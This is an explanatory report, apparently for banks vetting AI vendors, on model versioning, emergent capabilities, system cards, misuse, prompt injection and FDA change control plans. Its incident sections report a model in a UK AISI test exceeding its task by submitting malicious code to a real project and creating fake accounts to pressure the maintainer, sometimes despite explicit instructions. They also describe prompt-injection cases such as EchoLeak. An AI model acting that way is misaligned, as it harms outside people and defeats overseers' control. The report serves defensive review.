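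A customer can pin a version only until the provider retires it, and different providers may retire the same model at different times. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A vendor could have moved to Bedrock to gain time for testing, but the move would itself have been a change, because another host may use different filters or numerical precision. The vendor would have needed to test the model on Bedrock before using the extra months to choose a successor.

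Pinning a model name also fixes less than customers may expect. OpenAI has returned a code called a system fingerprint with its replies to help customers notice changes in the configuration behind a model. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprint observations for six model names over two months. None of the names, including the dated snapshots, stayed tied to a stable enough configuration. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI, but both findings can be right because a provider can alter its servers or software, and therefore the fingerprint, with hardly any effect on the model's answers. However, the dated GPT-4.1 snapshot in Facchini's audit behaved differently after a year, so pinning does not guarantee stable behaviour.

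Customers can identify ordinary software more reliably, using a content hash. This is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and in practice even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. A customer can calculate the hash of a program it has downloaded and compare it with the one in an audit report. If they match, the customer has the program that the auditor examined, though the match doesn't show that the program is safe.

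Abraham and Bucknall found one host, Replicate, that identifies each deployed model by a content hash and keeps older versions available. A customer can record the hash when it tests a model and request the same version later. Hosts can therefore offer fixed versions, but a remote customer can't calculate the hash and has to trust the host to run the version it names.

A hash of the weights would not have revealed Anthropic's bugs in August 2025, because they were in routing, server settings and a compiler. A more complete identifier would have to cover everything that affects the answers, including prompts, filters and hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest combining repeated outside tests of the model's behaviour with cryptographic attestation, in which the provider's own computers produce evidence of what they are running. Attestation needs the provider's cooperation. It is also possible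 to prove mathematically that a reply came from a particular model, but one method that Chauvin and colleagues describe takes several minutes to produce a proof for a fairly small model, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

A customer that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers has the most control. It can check the hash, keep the same software and decide when to change either. But it has to buy the hardware, find its own bugs and install security fixes that a provider would otherwise handle. For a small bank that bought a card-disputes assistant to avoid this work, a pinned snapshot and a regular set of test conversations will usually be more practical.

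## Whether new capabilities can be known at the time of purchase

A customer that pins its product to one snapshot may still not know everything the snapshot can do. The snapshot may have emergent capabilities, which are abilities that nobody specified or predicted and that people find only by testing or using the model. Questionnaires are a poor way to find these abilities, because vendors can list only what they know about.

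### How an ability can be missing from honest documents

Sometimes a capability is unknown at the time of purchase because nobody has tested for it. The furniture shop's assistant runs on a foundation model that can also write software. The vendor tested the assistant only on questions about sofas and deliveries, so the vendor's documents cover only those subjects. If visitors discover that the assistant will do their programming homework, the shop will pay for a use it didn't anticipate.

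An unchanged model can also do more when someone gives it better instructions, more tools or more time. In one set of hacking puzzles, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In a harder AISI test in November 2026, the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). All of that model's runs succeeded, but a 50-million-token limit would have stopped at least half of them too early.

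Vendors add tools to ordinary products too. Suppose the vendor of the card-disputes assistant connects it to email so that it can send confirmations. The assistant may then be able to write to merchants as well. A contract that requires notice only of new model versions would not cover this change, because the model is the same.

Other abilities come with the next version, which sometimes keeps the same name. AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a version saved during development) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a small company network. The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system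 that no model had completed before.

AI models' hacking abilities have developed quickly compared with the length of a typical contract. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. About a year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

### The dispute over sudden emergence

Researchers have disagreed about whether new abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when the scores jumped.

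Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is *p*^*L*. For a ten-token answer, it rises as follows:

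| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves steadily on each token can seem to learn a task all at once if the scoring rule gives no partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps came from two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

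Later work supported parts of both positions. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even when scoring gave partial credit. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave weaker models extra training on a task and could sometimes use the results to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would succeed at it.

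This method helps developers more than buyers, because a buyer rarely has a series of smaller models to experiment on. It also starts from a chosen task, so it won't reveal an ability that nobody thought to measure.

Even smooth improvement can surprise customers, because they usually need a whole job done correctly. If a claim form has ten fields and the assistant's accuracy on each rises from 90% to 99%, the share of forms without a mistake rises from 35% to 90%. The assistant will seem to the bank's staff to have suddenly learned to file claims, and they may start relying on it before anyone has tested it.

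### GPT-6 Astra and the hardened network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports a large change between versions. Zero Energy is a simulated company network and AISI's hardest test of hacking ability. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no planted weak route for models to find. The models started with access to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the research department's computers without human help.

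*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

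Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Zorz reports that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. AISI had also misconfigured the router, which let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

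The result is therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform against a company actively defending itself. It is stronger evidence that the versions differ, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed.

Suppose a bank had reviewed an IT-support agent in July 2026, when it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the vendor had moved it to GPT-6 Astra in the autumn. The July file would have correctly recorded that OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "High", below "Critical". OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

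The bank would have had some warning. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the upcoming Astra model. A bank that followed OpenAI's announcements could have reopened its review before the vendor switched models.

It would have been harder to find out what the new model could do on a network like the bank's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A reader could reasonably have concluded that a well-protected network was still safe. AISI's result makes that conclusion look weaker, though it doesn't directly contradict it, given the router mistake and the disabled protections. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

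The July review could still have established which systems the agent could reach and which accounts it could use. But a reviewer may have approved a barrier between the support desk and the payment system because no software of that kind could get past it. That judgement depends on what the model can do, so a bank would do well to mark such judgements in its file and recheck them whenever the model changes.

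### Claude Mythos 5 and the software project

In the Zero Energy test, the models attacked a simulated network because AISI had told them to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which models acted without such instructions. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

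In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which it said partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible by permitted means, but other runs went wrong even with correct instructions.

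AISI later replayed the incident in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked the model directly in the same situations, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person.

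Asking a product how it would behave can be a poor way to review it. A bank could ask its card-disputes assistant whether it would ever discourage a valid claim, get a firm no, and learn little about how it handles a long and difficult conversation. The bank's 200 test conversations are better evidence because they show what the assistant does.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

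Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

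The rate fell sharply from Mythos 5 to 5.1 but rose across three successive OpenAI models. A customer therefore can't assume that a new version will behave better than the last, or that a small change in version number means a small change in behavior.

The figures are hard to interpret, however. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected that someone was testing their conduct, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet.

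iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation, mainly for defensive security work, so few customers could have bought it. Even an invited customer would have struggled to learn about this behaviour before buying, since AISI had not expected anything so severe.

Asking about past incidents might not have helped either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, because its first search had missed the relevant records. If a customer had asked in May about past incidents, Anthropic could have left this one out in good faith.

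A vendor review could have helped by examining the conditions the model worked under. A reviewer can ask whether an agent has open internet access, whether anyone is watching it, and whether a person must approve messages to outsiders. In the July test, the model had open internet access, AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test, and a person stopped the worst attempt.

AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models. According to its incident report, it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A bank could easily make the same mistake with an agent it approved a year ago.

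### System cards as evidence for buyers

Developers look for dangerous abilities themselves. Large developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing what the model can do, how they tested it and which safeguards it has. Customers can read these documents without negotiating for them, and few could afford to repeat the tests.

OpenAI's publications on GPT-6 Astra describe an evaluation that can block a model before staff use it, and repeated tests against known ways of bypassing safeguards. OpenAI reports that, in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer using the public version would therefore have protections that AISI had turned off.

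These tests concentrate on severe harms such as cyberattacks, so a bank can read a whole system card without learning whether the model will give customers the right deadline for a dispute. Launch announcements cover ordinary work in more detail, but they are also advertisements. For example, OpenAI says that Astra is better than earlier models at keeping track of a task when the user adds new instructions. That would help the card-disputes assistant, but the bank would still have to check whether the model keeps track when an upset customer keeps changing the subject.

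The tested version may also differ from the one on sale. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Investigating models for misalignment* covers a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Early testing can reveal problems before the public is exposed to them, but it makes it even harder for a buyer to match published safety results to the model in service.

Developers may not know enough when they write the document. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on gradual release and live monitoring. AISI says tests for misaligned behaviour are still at an early stage, while capability tests are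 more established.

Vendors also revise their risk documents. Anthropic (2026) published a risk report on Mythos Preview on 7 April and revised it three days later. One correction clarified that a test of Anthropic's monitoring system had covered only one key component. A customer that kept only the first version could have overestimated the evidence, so a reviewer should record the document's date and check for revisions.

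A system card is most useful to a buyer as a reason to reassess a product. If a developer raises its rating of a model's hacking ability, a bank can review every product that uses the model and has access to sensitive systems. An unchanged rating doesn't show that the model does the bank's own work as well as before.

### Abilities that matter to a particular customer

Developers and government institutes look mainly for abilities that could harm the public. Many abilities that would trouble a single customer do not interest them. The abilities that would trouble the bank with the card-disputes assistant overlap only partly with those that could harm the public.

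| New ability or tendency | Importance to the public | Importance to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into hardened networks | High, because attackers could use it | High for the bank's own defences; low through an assistant that can reach only dispute records |
| Taking unauthorised steps to finish a task | High if the model can act on the internet | High if the assistant can send messages or change records |
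| Reading photographs | Low | High, because customers may upload receipts that show other people's card details |
| Completing a claim form without help | Low | High, because an error could cost a customer money |

The bank has to rely on its own security against criminals who use hacking models, since no vendor's answer can remove that risk. A new ability to read photographs matters only because of how the bank uses the product, so the bank is the most likely to think of testing it.

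The bank can't list every ability a foundation model might have, but it can list what the assistant needs to do its job. It might let the assistant take typed questions, access the customer's own dispute and create draft claims, and block everything else. If the next version can read photographs, the bank keeps the upload button off until it has tested that ability.

Such limits work well for files, accounts and payments, because ordinary software can block access to them regardless of what the model can do. They work less well for conversation, because a more persuasive model needs no new permission to talk customers out of valid claims. The bank will therefore notice the change only by testing the new version or reading what it tells customers.

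## Whether vendor reviews can cover misuse

Most of the failures described so far were accidents. Misuse usually involves someone who is trying to get the harmful result and will look for whatever the reviewer forgot. How much a vendor review can help depends on who that person is and whether the vendor has any control over them. The bank's card-disputes assistant could be involved in three kinds of misuse, and the bank would face a fourth even if it had never bought the assistant.

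| Kind of misuse | Example | Who can do most to prevent it | Coverage in an ordinary vendor review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor mishandles customer data | A thief takes dispute records through badly protected software at the vendor | The vendor and its suppliers | Good |
| The customer's own staff or users misuse the model | A bank employee uses the assistant to look up a neighbour's spending | The bank | Partial, because the review looks mainly at the vendor's staff |
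| An outsider steers the model through text it reads | A merchant hides an instruction in a document about a disputed sale | The vendor and the model developer, while the bank can limit the damage | Partial, because standard questions rarely mention it |
| A criminal uses a similar model against the customer | A gang uses AI to break into the bank's network | The bank's security team, and the developer of whatever model the gang uses | None |

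### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

Much of a standard review, including its questions about encryption, staff access, subcontractors and breach notices, concerns mishandled data. These questions apply to AI developers as much as to any other company, as Anthropic found in October 2026.

Cathedral, a security start-up a few months old, ran AI agents against Anthropic under a programme that lets outside researchers test the company's systems. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

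Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as much less serious. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also says Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the "12 hours" covers only the successful part, as Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out.

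凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's report, says the systems held some business contacts and basic account records of customers and partners. Anthropic says the researchers did not reach customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, source code or model weights. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

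The two companies disagree about how much the intrusion mattered, but they agree that the agents got in through software from Anthropic's suppliers. Conventional vendor management addresses that route directly. A questionnaire would probably not have uncovered the flaws, since the suppliers may not have known about them. But a customer with a good process for reviewing suppliers knows which tools it has connected to its systems, limits what each tool can reach and can switch one off quickly. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it.

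A bank that uses Claude is one step further from the suppliers. It can ask how Anthropic manages them, but an audit report that uses the carve-out method may leave out the suppliers' own controls. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has publicly named the suppliers, so the bank can't easily find out whether it uses the same software.

### Misuse by staff and users

A review of the vendor's staff won't stop a bank employee from looking up a neighbour's disputes. The developer's safeguards are unlikely to stop it either, because the employee's request looks exactly like a legitimate one. The bank can catch it by checking the records each employee opens against their assigned cases.

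The vendor review can still help the bank do this. A reviewer can ask whether the product logs requests by named user, how long the vendor keeps the logs, and whether the bank can restrict each employee to certain records. SOC 2 reports also commonly list "complementary user entity controls", which are steps the vendor assumes its customers will take, such as closing the accounts of people who leave. If the bank doesn't read this list, former employees may keep their access even if the vendor is well run.

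Members of the public are harder to manage, since the bank can't train or discipline them. Some will invent a story to get help with a false claim, and others will try to make the assistant say something embarrassing. The bank can include such attempts in its test conversations. It should also read the vendor's usage policy to learn whether the vendor or developer can suspend the whole service because of what a few users do.

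### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider puts instructions into text that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its user's or operator's wishes. It works because a language model receives the vendor's system prompt, the customer's question and any document retrieved to answer it as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to treat the document as information and not as orders, but training only makes the right response more likely. Ordinary software can enforce a firmer boundary by keeping commands and data in separate channels.

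The card-disputes assistant is exposed because merchants are entitled to respond to disputes. When a customer says a sofa never arrived, the shop may send a delivery record, and the assistant may summarise it. A dishonest merchant could add text that leads the assistant to tell the customer the case is closed. The merchant needs no password to do this and has no contract with the vendor.

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents, had the same structure. The security firm Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025 and called it EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email and send internal information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own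 servers and said it had not affected any customers.

The repair complicates the case for giving customers control over updates. Microsoft could protect every customer at once because it controlled the product, and a contract that required 30 days' notice of every change would have left them exposed for longer. Allowing vendors to give notice up to 24 hours after an urgent security fix, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem. The bank still has to repeat its tests, because a filter that blocks suspicious documents may also block legitimate ones.

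Developers have published some measurements of how often such attacks succeed. When Anthropic began a trial of a browser assistant in August 2025, it reported results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. In November 2025 it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, against an automated attacker that combined several known techniques. It said that even 1% was a meaningful risk. The two tests differed, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly. Anthropic has since replaced the models, so a bank would need the equivalent figure for the model it uses now.

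It would also need to know what the percentage counts, because a vendor that reports a 1% attack success rate could mean 1% of individual attempts or 1% of scenarios. If 1% of individual attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the attacker succeeds in only 1% of scenarios, even after many attempts at each, the defence is much stronger.

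The same difficulty limits what the bank can learn from its 200 test conversations. The calculation that 200 clean results put the failure rate below 1.5% holds only if the tests resemble the conversations the assistant will have, and an attacker chooses the unusual conversations in which the assistant fails. The bank can ask for results from skilled testers who adapted their attacks to the defences, and for repeat tests after changes to the model, the filters or the sources the assistant reads. But it should assume that some attacks will work, and limit what the assistant could then do.

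### When the assistant can send payments

Suppose the bank is happy with its assistant and decides to save staff time. Until now the assistant has drafted claims for employees to check. An administrator at the bank changes a setting to let the assistant send customers a temporary credit of up to $500 while the bank investigates.

A successful deception now results in money leaving the bank, where before it resulted in a bad draft on an employee's desk. Yet nothing in the vendor file changes. The vendor is as solvent as before, its certificates are valid, and the assistant runs on the same pinned snapshot with the same system prompt. If the bank repeated its 200 conversations, the assistant would give the same advice. No notice clause applies, because neither the vendor nor the developer has changed anything.

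| Permission | Possible result of one manipulated conversation | Limit that works whatever the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the disputes process | A customer gets bad advice | None that is complete; the bank can sample conversations |
| Read dispute records | The assistant reveals private information | Access only to the records of the customer who has logged in |
| Draft a claim | A false claim reaches an employee | The employee checks it before filing |
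| Send a credit | The bank pays up to $500 | A payment cap, and payment only to the customer's existing account |

The bank's losses also depend on how quickly people copy a trick that works. Suppose 20 dishonest customers a month try to persuade the assistant to issue a $500 credit, and one succeeds. The bank loses $500, which may be less than it saves in wages. Then somebody posts a more effective approach online, and 400 people try it over a weekend. If half succeed, the bank loses $100,000 before its staff return on Monday.

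A daily cap of $5,000, enforced by the payment system, would limit the weekend's loss to $10,000, but fraudsters could use up the allowance and leave honest customers waiting. Paying only into the customer's existing account would stop an outsider from redirecting a credit, though it wouldn't stop a customer who lies about a purchase. Requiring an employee to approve each credit would catch more fraud, but the bank would lose much of the time it hoped to save, and an employee with hundreds of approvals a day may stop reading them.

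The bank should now rate the product as riskier, in line with the OCC's principle that controls should follow consequences. But the vendor team may not hear that an administrator has changed a setting. A bank can solve this by treating any new permission like a new purchase, with the same people approving it. It would also need new tests in which people try to obtain money dishonestly, since the original conversations concerned only advice.

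### Criminals with no link to the vendor

A bank that buys no AI products still faces criminals who use them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations. An organisation did not have to be an Anthropic customer to be a target. Smith (2025) quotes Anthropic's warning that "less experienced and resourced groups" could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind.

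The developer can make such attacks harder by detecting and banning the people responsible, and its customers may reasonably care whether it does. But a bank gains little protection by asking its own vendors about this, because attackers can use another developer's model or run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no provider monitors its use.

This risk therefore belongs to the bank's general security work, such as fixing software flaws quickly, limiting employees' access and confirming unusual payment requests by a separate route. The vendor team can help by identifying which suppliers have connections into the bank's network, since an attacker may get in through one of them. The New York regulator's advice that powerful new models can require fresh risk assessments also applies here.

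### Safeguards and access tiers

Developers' protections against misuse also change, sometimes separately from the model. Anthropic, for example, sells one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A reviewer who recorded only the underlying model would miss the main difference between the two products.

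The safeguards also affect which model answers. When Anthropic launched the first version of this pair in June, it sent queries on some sensitive topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards as deliberately cautious and says that they sometimes caught harmless requests, but triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. With Fable 5.2, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Companies that use the API must configure the fallback themselves.

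So a vendor can truthfully say that its product uses Fable 5.2 while some customers' questions go to a different model. This would rarely affect the card-disputes assistant, but it could matter a great deal to the bank's security team, whose ordinary questions about malicious software resemble the ones the safeguards are designed to detect. That team should test the fallback model too and ask how the vendor has configured it.

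Anthropic also changed Fable 5's biology safeguards after release so that they would catch fewer harmless requests. The model kept its name, but a laboratory using it could have received different answers to the same questions. Separately, Anthropic made Fable 5 unavailable for a time and later restored it, so the exit plan in a conventional vendor review is still worth having.

A model's name doesn't always identify the level of access. Security teams can apply for advanced hacking-related abilities on Mythos 5.2 and on two models Anthropic sells to the public, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Two vendors could therefore both name Opus 5.5 in their questionnaires but have different safeguards. The reviewer should ask whether the vendor's account has this wider access and, if so, whether the bank's product uses it. A vendor that obtained the access for its own security research has no obvious reason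 to give it to a disputes assistant.

Protecting against misuse can conflict with protecting data. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days to monitor for safety problems. A traditional reviewer would prefer a vendor that keeps nothing, but a provider that deletes everything immediately is less likely to notice a pattern of abuse. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's proposed solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as a combination of zero data retention and automated monitoring. The monitoring runs on prompts and replies stored in the customer's own systems. Until it is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero retention and add the monitoring later. A bank that takes this option should record that it has chosen more privacy and, for now, less monitoring.

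Developers' judgements about whether their safeguards are good enough can change within months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class, then released a public version less than three months later. On 30 November, the company paused general release of new advanced models to make sure that safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

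The pause gives customers more time to test the models they already have, but the behavior of those models may still change during it. Anthropic could add improved filters to products already on sale, as it did with Fable 5's biology safeguards, so a customer that keeps the same model may still need to repeat its tests.

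## How predetermined change control plans work

Customers of a hosted AI model can often test a new version only after it is in service. In the United States, medical device manufacturers can use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to set the tests for a new version before it exists. A manufacturer submits the plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer may later make the changes listed in the plan without another review, as long as each change passes the plan's tests.

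### Why the FDA needed a new approach

The FDA authorises a device in the form submitted. The riskiest devices need premarket approval. Many others go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. After authorisation, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs another submission.

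This rule works well enough for a hip implant but is awkward for AI software. A manufacturer can often improve a model by retraining it on more patients' data, and retraining can alter any of its answers. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that approval has sometimes taken more than a year for AI devices. It also counts 53,315 supplements (applications to change an approved device) for 1,678 devices with premarket approval, or about 32 per device. The paper prints this average as 3177, without the decimal point.

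Manufacturers have sold AI devices with "locked" models, which Healthcare Dive describes as algorithms that can't change over time. Locking a model prevents behaviour drift but not data drift. If a hospital replaces its scanners, a model trained on the old scanners' images may become less accurate, and the manufacturer may need the FDA's permission to retrain it.

### From a discussion paper to a law

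*Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), an FDA draft covering all device types, traces the idea to earlier policies. For example, since 2017 a manufacturer has generally been able to change a device's expiry date without a new 510(k) if it uses the test methods from its earlier submission. The FDA proposed a similar approach for AI in a 2019 discussion paper, and it accepted some plans before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Al-Faruque's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026).

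Congress added section 515C to the main US law on medical devices on 29 December 2022. Under this section, a manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak device authorised by promising a better version later.

Section 515C also limits how later products can use an updated device as a predicate. A competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version the manufacturer has since changed under its plan. Otherwise the FDA could clear new devices because they resembled something it had never examined. The updated version can serve as a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

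The FDA issued draft guidance on these plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It reissued the guidance in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk's (2025) summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, lists the same main elements as the 2024 text. Other countries may follow, since an international forum of device regulators finalised its own document on such plans in August 2026.

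The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers can choose whether to have a plan. But an authorised plan is part of the device's marketing authorisation, so a manufacturer that uses the plan has to follow it.

### The description of modifications

A plan has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care units that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level. The software sounds an alarm when its AI model detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies.

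The description of modifications would set out that change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. The FDA recommends that the description cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a general intention to improve the model wouldn't be enough. The manufacturer should also specify whether people or software will make the change, whether every device will receive it and how often updates will happen.

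The FDA considers three types of change generally suitable for these plans. The first is an improvement in measured performance after retraining on new data of the same kind. The second is a change in inputs or compatibility, such as accepting images from another make of scanner or adding the patient's age. The third is a change in use within the existing patient population, such as better performance for a subgroup that previously had too little data.

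| Device in the FDA's examples | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that helps primary care staff assess skin lesions | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet preset specifications | Using a thermal camera, or giving results directly to patients |
| Software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes | Finding more misplaced tubes, and working with more X-ray machines | Also looking for collapsed lungs |
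| Software that highlights possible cancers during imaging with a drug | Working faster without losing accuracy beyond a preset level | Using a different dose of the drug |

By law, a change under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA thinks the change should generally also stay within the indications for use, which identify the condition and patients the device is for. In the feeding-tube example, the retrained model detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes, but the manufacturer still needs a new submission because the FDA didn't consider that use when it reviewed the plan.

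### The modification protocol

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. The FDA asks for four components.

| Component | What the manufacturer sets out | Possible entry for the patient monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect data, establish the correct answers and keep test data away from developers | Records from several hospitals, with separate patients for training and testing |
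| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | Retrain when records from 5,000 new patients are available |
| Performance evaluation | Measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, which are thresholds fixed in advance | Significantly fewer false alarms, and no more than a small loss in the share of emergencies detected |
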